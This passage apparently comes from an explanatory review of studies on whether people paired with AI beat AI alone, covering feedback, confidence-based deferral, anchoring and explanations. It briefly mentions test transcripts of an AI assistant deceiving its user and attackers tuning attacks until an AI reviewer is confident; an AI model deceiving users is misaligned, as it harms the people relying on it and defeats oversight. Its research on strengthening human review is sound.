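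Newer AI doesn't seem to have changed the overall pattern. *Confirmation bias* (2025) notes that the 2024 analysis found no overall effect in either direction when limited to studies from 2022–23, which might have been a sign of improvement. But in *AutoAnalysis*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) looked only at generative AI and found that people with AI did worse than the better of the two alone (g = −0.35), though better than people alone (g = +0.53).

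AI agents searched for papers, read them and extracted the data for this update, and the researchers checked only 30 papers at each stage. Only 171 of its 1,955 comparisons included the AI working alone, so most studies of people using AI don't test whether the person was needed. The update found better results when people and AI handled different parts of a task, but those experiments may have differed from the others in other ways too.

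### Did people have a chance to learn?

A person who never finds out when the AI was wrong can't learn when to distrust it. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human—AI synergy* (Berger, Burton and colleagues, 2026) re-examined the 74 papers behind the 2024 analysis and found that participants received the right answers as feedback in only 10 of them. The typical study had one session, no practice and about 30 cases.

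They then compared the results with and without feedback, again measured against the better of the two:

| | Without feedback | With feedback |
|---|---|---|
| All experiments | −0.17 (272 comparisons) | +0.12 (98 comparisons) |
| Experiments where the AI explained its answers | −0.31 (148 comparisons) | +0.30 (24 comparisons) |

Only the −0.31 is clearly different from zero. When the AI gave explanations, the estimated difference from feedback was large, at 0.60, but its 95% interval runs from 0 to 0.94. When the AI gave none, feedback made no clear difference.

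This makes sense if an explanation mainly makes an answer more convincing. Someone who later learns that the answer was wrong can start to recognise bad explanations. But none of the studies randomly assigned who got feedback, so the studies that gave it may have had better results for other reasons. Berger, Burton and colleagues acknowledge this and call for experiments that vary feedback.

In three studies with data on each case, people learned to side with the AI when it was better than they were and they had useful signals to learn from. That would remove much of the loss, but a person who has simply learned to agree with the AI can't beat it.

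Security analysts and financial advisers often get poor feedback. An analyst who closes an alert about a real attack may not learn of the mistake for months, if ever. A sensible portfolio can lose money while a reckless one does well. Blind audits of closed alerts would give analysts some of the missing feedback, but it's harder to see what would do the same for advisers.

### How much could combining answers gain?

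Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, tested a simple way to combine people and AI, letting each answer separately and then choosing one of the two answers. They collected 1,886 items, from science questions to transcripts in which an AI assistant might be deceiving its user. They left out 300 items that were too easy for the AI and used some of the rest to set their rules, which left 952 for the test.

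OpenAI's GPT-5-mini was right on 68.9% of the items, and a majority vote of about three people was right on 49.9%. The best rule for choosing between the model's answer and the vote was right on 69.3%. That is 0.4 points better than the model alone, or about four items, which is too small a gain to distinguish from luck.

The AI was wrong and people were right on only 8.9% of items. Together with the two accuracy figures, and assuming they all refer to the same items, this gives the rest of the table:

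| | People right | People wrong |
|---|---|---|
| AI right | 41.0% | 27.9% |
| AI wrong | 8.9% | 22.2% |

It makes no difference whose answer a rule picks when both are right or both are wrong. The gain over the AI alone, in percentage points, is therefore:

gain = 8.9 × f − 27.9 × h

Here f is the share of the AI's fixable mistakes where the rule picks the people's answer, and h is the same share for cases where only the AI was right. A perfect rule has f = 1 and h = 0, so it gains 8.9 points and reaches 77.8%, the highest accuracy possible for any rule that chooses between these answers. Always picking the people's answer loses 19 points (8.9 − 27.9).

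There is a gain only if f is more than about three times h, so the difficulty is knowing when to trust the people. The best rule got less than a twentieth of the possible gain, even though people had the right answer in all 8.9% of those cases.

The people were not experts, and specialists would probably catch more of the AI's mistakes. But human review can't raise accuracy by more than the AI's error rate, so even a perfect reviewer adds only three percentage points to an AI that is right 97% of the time.

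The limit applies only to choosing between two finished answers. On 22.2% of the items, both answers were wrong, and a conversation might have produced one that neither had alone. *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy* (Riedl and Weidmann, 2026) found evidence of this in data on 667 people who answered multiple-choice questions, first alone and then while chatting with an AI. People alone were right 55.5% of the time and GPT-4o alone 71%, and together they did better than either. Even Llama-3.1-8B, which was right only 39% of the time alone, raised people's accuracy by about 16 points.

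People improved even on questions that the AI couldn't answer alone, so they weren't just copying it. Riedl and Weidmann ran the same analysis on an older experiment in which 1,621 people received a fixed recommendation and couldn't reply to it. In that experiment, people with AI did worse than people alone on every question the AI got wrong.

This is the best evidence for synergy so far, and it fits the trial by Yu and colleagues, in which penetration testers got further by redirecting an agent that was stuck. But both models are old, and a current agent that checks its own work might get some of the same benefit without a person. Also, many reviewers in security and finance receive a finished verdict or draft and click a button, without any conversation.

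### Passing uncertain cases to a person

The most common rule is to keep the AI's answer when its confidence is high and pass the other cases to a person. This works only if the AI's confidence is well calibrated, meaning answers with 90% confidence are right about 90% of the time.

Suppose an AI reviews 100 cases. It is 90% sure of its answer in 80 of them and 40% sure in the other 20, which go to a person who is right 70% of the time. If the AI is well calibrated, it would be right on 72 of the first group and 8 of the second. If it is poorly calibrated and would be right on 80% of both groups, its confidence doesn't show which cases it is more likely to get wrong.

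| | Good calibration | Poor calibration |
|---|---|---|
| AI right on the 80 confident cases | 72 | 64 |
| AI right on the 20 uncertain cases | 8 | 16 |
| AI alone, all 100 cases | 80 | 80 |
| Person right on the 20 uncertain cases | 14 | 14 |
| AI and person together | 86 | 78 |

The AI and the person each perform equally well in both columns, and the workload is the same, but the person adds six correct answers in one column and removes two in the other. A company that knows only the AI's overall accuracy can't tell whether a person would add correct answers or remove them.

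A milder kind of poor calibration is easy to fix. If the AI always overstates its confidence, and gives 99% when it should give 90%, it is still wrong most often on the cases where its confidence is lowest, so the company only has to move the cut-off.

Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Complementarity*, got this rule to work at Google DeepMind. Their AI checked the facts in 1,918 sentences and was right on 87.7%, compared with 80.6% for a majority vote of people. They ran the AI 50 times on each sentence and used the level of agreement as its confidence. On the 280 least certain sentences, the AI was right 60.5% of the time and people 71.3%. The gain is:

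share of cases passed on × (people's accuracy on them − AI's accuracy on them) = 14.6% × 10.8 points = 1.6 points

That took the total to 89.3%. Jain and colleagues chose the cut-off using the same sentences, so the gain may be slightly overstated, though a range of other cut-offs also worked.

The same idea helped Xu and colleagues much less. On their least certain test items, the AI was right 37.7% of the time and a majority vote of people 35.2%, because items that were hard for the AI were usually hard for people too. The AI's confidence was useless on the deception items, since it was higher for a right answer than for a wrong one only about half the time.

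That is a bad sign for security, where the hard cases usually involve deception. But these tasks were also where people's mistakes differed most from the AI's. In one set of conversations, people were better at noticing social engineering (manipulating someone into doing something unsafe), and the AI was better at noticing technical threats. A company might do better to send cases to a person based on their type rather than the AI's confidence, although the study didn't test this.

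### Does it matter who judges first?

People's judgements tend to shift towards the first opinion they see, which psychologists call anchoring. Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) measured this in *Stuck on Suggestions* with 28 pathology experts, who estimated the percentage of tumour cells in images and repeated the task with AI advice at least two weeks later. The advice made them more accurate overall. But it influenced the final estimate almost as much as the expert's own first estimate did, and in about 7% of cases an expert gave up a correct estimate for a wrong one. Time pressure didn't make this more common, but it made the resulting errors larger.

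Asking the person to judge first should prevent some of this. *From Tool to Teammate* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomised trial that compared using the AI first with using it second. In the trial, 70 American doctors diagnosed written cases with a version of GPT-4. One group could use the AI from the start. The other group answered first, then gave the AI the case and their answers, and could revise.

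| | Average score |
|---|---|
| Doctors without AI | 75% |
| Doctor first, then AI | 82% |
| AI first, then doctor | 85% |
| AI alone | 87% (90% in the paper's abstract) |

Doctors who made their own judgment before seeing the AI's did no better than doctors who saw the AI's first. The three-point difference between the groups could easily be chance, but the doctors who saw the AI first did significantly better on the final diagnosis and next steps. Neither group did better than the AI alone.

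One reason may be that the AI was anchoring too. When it saw the doctor's answers, its own list included all three of the doctor's diagnoses in 48% of the cases the researchers checked, compared with 3% when it hadn't seen any. This happened even though it was told to analyse the case independently first. The second opinion the doctors received therefore partly repeated their own. A simple fix is to give the AI the case without the person's answer.

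The trial also used an AI that was usually right, and the researchers didn't plant any mistakes, whereas Bono did in the phishing trial. Being influenced by the AI helps when it is right. The main reason for asking people to judge first is that the AI may be wrong, and the trial doesn't show which order is safer in that case.

*Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that never shows anyone the AI's answer. A person and the AI judge each case separately, and if they disagree, a second person decides. The researchers calculated how this would have performed on 10 existing datasets, including ones on skin cancer, colonoscopy and fake videos. It beat giving people the AI's advice on all 10, by about 4.5 points on average.

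The reason is that people who disagreed with the AI were too stubborn, which is surprising after the phishing trial. When the AI was right and they were wrong, they switched to its answer only 34% of the time, while an independent second person agreed with the AI in 71% of such cases. The second person rejected only 47% of the AI's mistakes, compared with 80% for people who saw its advice. The method still did better overall because the AI was right 77% of the time.

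It doesn't always beat the AI alone, though. If everyone's mistakes are independent, the accuracy of the method simplifies to:

accuracy = p² + 2 × p × (1 − p) × a

Here p is the accuracy of each person and a is the accuracy of the AI. The first term covers cases where both people would be right, and the second covers cases where they would differ and the AI is right. If the AI is right 90% of the time, the combined accuracy is 92.8% with people who are right 80% of the time, and 86.8% with people who are right 70% of the time. People need to be right 75% of the time for the combination to match the AI alone. In practice this threshold will often be higher, because people and AI tend to make mistakes on the same cases.

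The method also takes a lot of human work. Someone has to judge every case from scratch, and in the 10 datasets a second person had to judge 22% to 49% of the cases. That much work would be reasonable for deciding whether to shut down a payment server, but not for checking a thousand reported emails a day.

### Do explanations, confidence scores or forced judgement help?

AI explanations have a mixed record. They made no significant difference in the 2024 analysis. The 2026 update linked them to larger gains over people alone, but that doesn't show that they help people with AI beat the AI alone. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites five studies with 731 participants in which explanations reduced over-reliance only when checking the answer took less effort than solving the problem. An explanation that points to a misspelled web address in a suspicious email meets that condition, but a page of argument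 about why a portfolio suits a client probably doesn't.

Jain and colleagues tried showing people different parts of the AI's work on the uncertain sentences. Search results and quotations from sources were the most useful:

| Accuracy of individual people | No help | Search results and quotations |
|---|---|---|
| When the AI's verdict was right | 71.3% | 79.3% |
| When the AI's verdict was wrong | 61.5% | 64.0% |

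When people saw the quotations but not the AI's verdict, their majority votes improved enough to raise the accuracy of the whole system from 89.3% to 91.3%. Adding the AI's reasoning and verdict helped people even more when the AI was right, but made their judgments significantly worse when it was wrong.

When people from the same pool had more practice, the quotations no longer helped, and showing them everything, including the AI's verdict and confidence, made them less accurate than having no help. An employer would have to keep retesting the display as its staff improved.

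Showing people the AI's confidence doesn't seem to help much either. It made no significant difference in the 2024 analysis, and in the fact-checking study a verdict with a confidence score led people to accept more of the AI's mistakes. The same scores were useful for deciding which sentences to send to people. It seems better to use the scores to choose which cases people review, and then hide the scores from them.

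Some designs force people to think before they accept an AI's answer, for example by making them commit to their own first. According to *AI Watchdog*, this reduces automation bias more reliably than explanations do when people make single decisions. But it also cites a study of 373 people judging the risk of violence by psychiatric patients, in which none of three such designs reduced the AI's biasing effect. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) reports that in earlier research the most effective designs were often the ones people found most frustrating. An analyst with a long queue will be tempted to enter any answer just to see the AI's.

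Paying people differently may reduce over-reliance on AI. *When Thinking Pays Off* (2025) reports an experiment in which 180 people classified images. Incentives that changed dynamically reduced over-reliance and improved results, while fixed incentives led people to game the system.

### Few experts, few attackers and short tasks

Most of this research is not closely related to the work of a security analyst or an adviser. Xu and colleagues and Jain and colleagues recruited people online who had no special training in the subjects. Experts may do better. In the 2026 update, people recruited through crowdwork sites benefited less from AI than other participants did, and among the pathologists, more experienced people relied less on its advice. But the doctors were experts and still didn't beat the AI.

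Attackers are a bigger problem because, unlike hotel reviews and medical images, they adapt to a company's review rules. If analysts see only the cases the AI is unsure about, an attacker can vary an attack until the AI is confident that it is harmless. Confidence scores that were well calibrated last month may then be wrong for these attacks. Even the deception items in the study by Xu and colleagues were fixed transcripts, so the study didn't test what happens when people adapt to the reviewers.

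The tasks were also short. The doctors spent about 11 minutes on a case and had all the facts on paper, while a penetration test can take two weeks and an adviser may work with a client for decades. Over that time, a person might add more by noticing changes, or less by getting used to approving whatever the AI proposes. The averages cover only cases that somebody reviewed. In the SOC simulation, the outcomes of the unreviewed alerts were enough to reverse the result.

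All of these calculations also need a right answer for each case. Portfolio advice has none, so researchers can measure how far an adviser changes the AI's recommendation, but not whether the change improved it.
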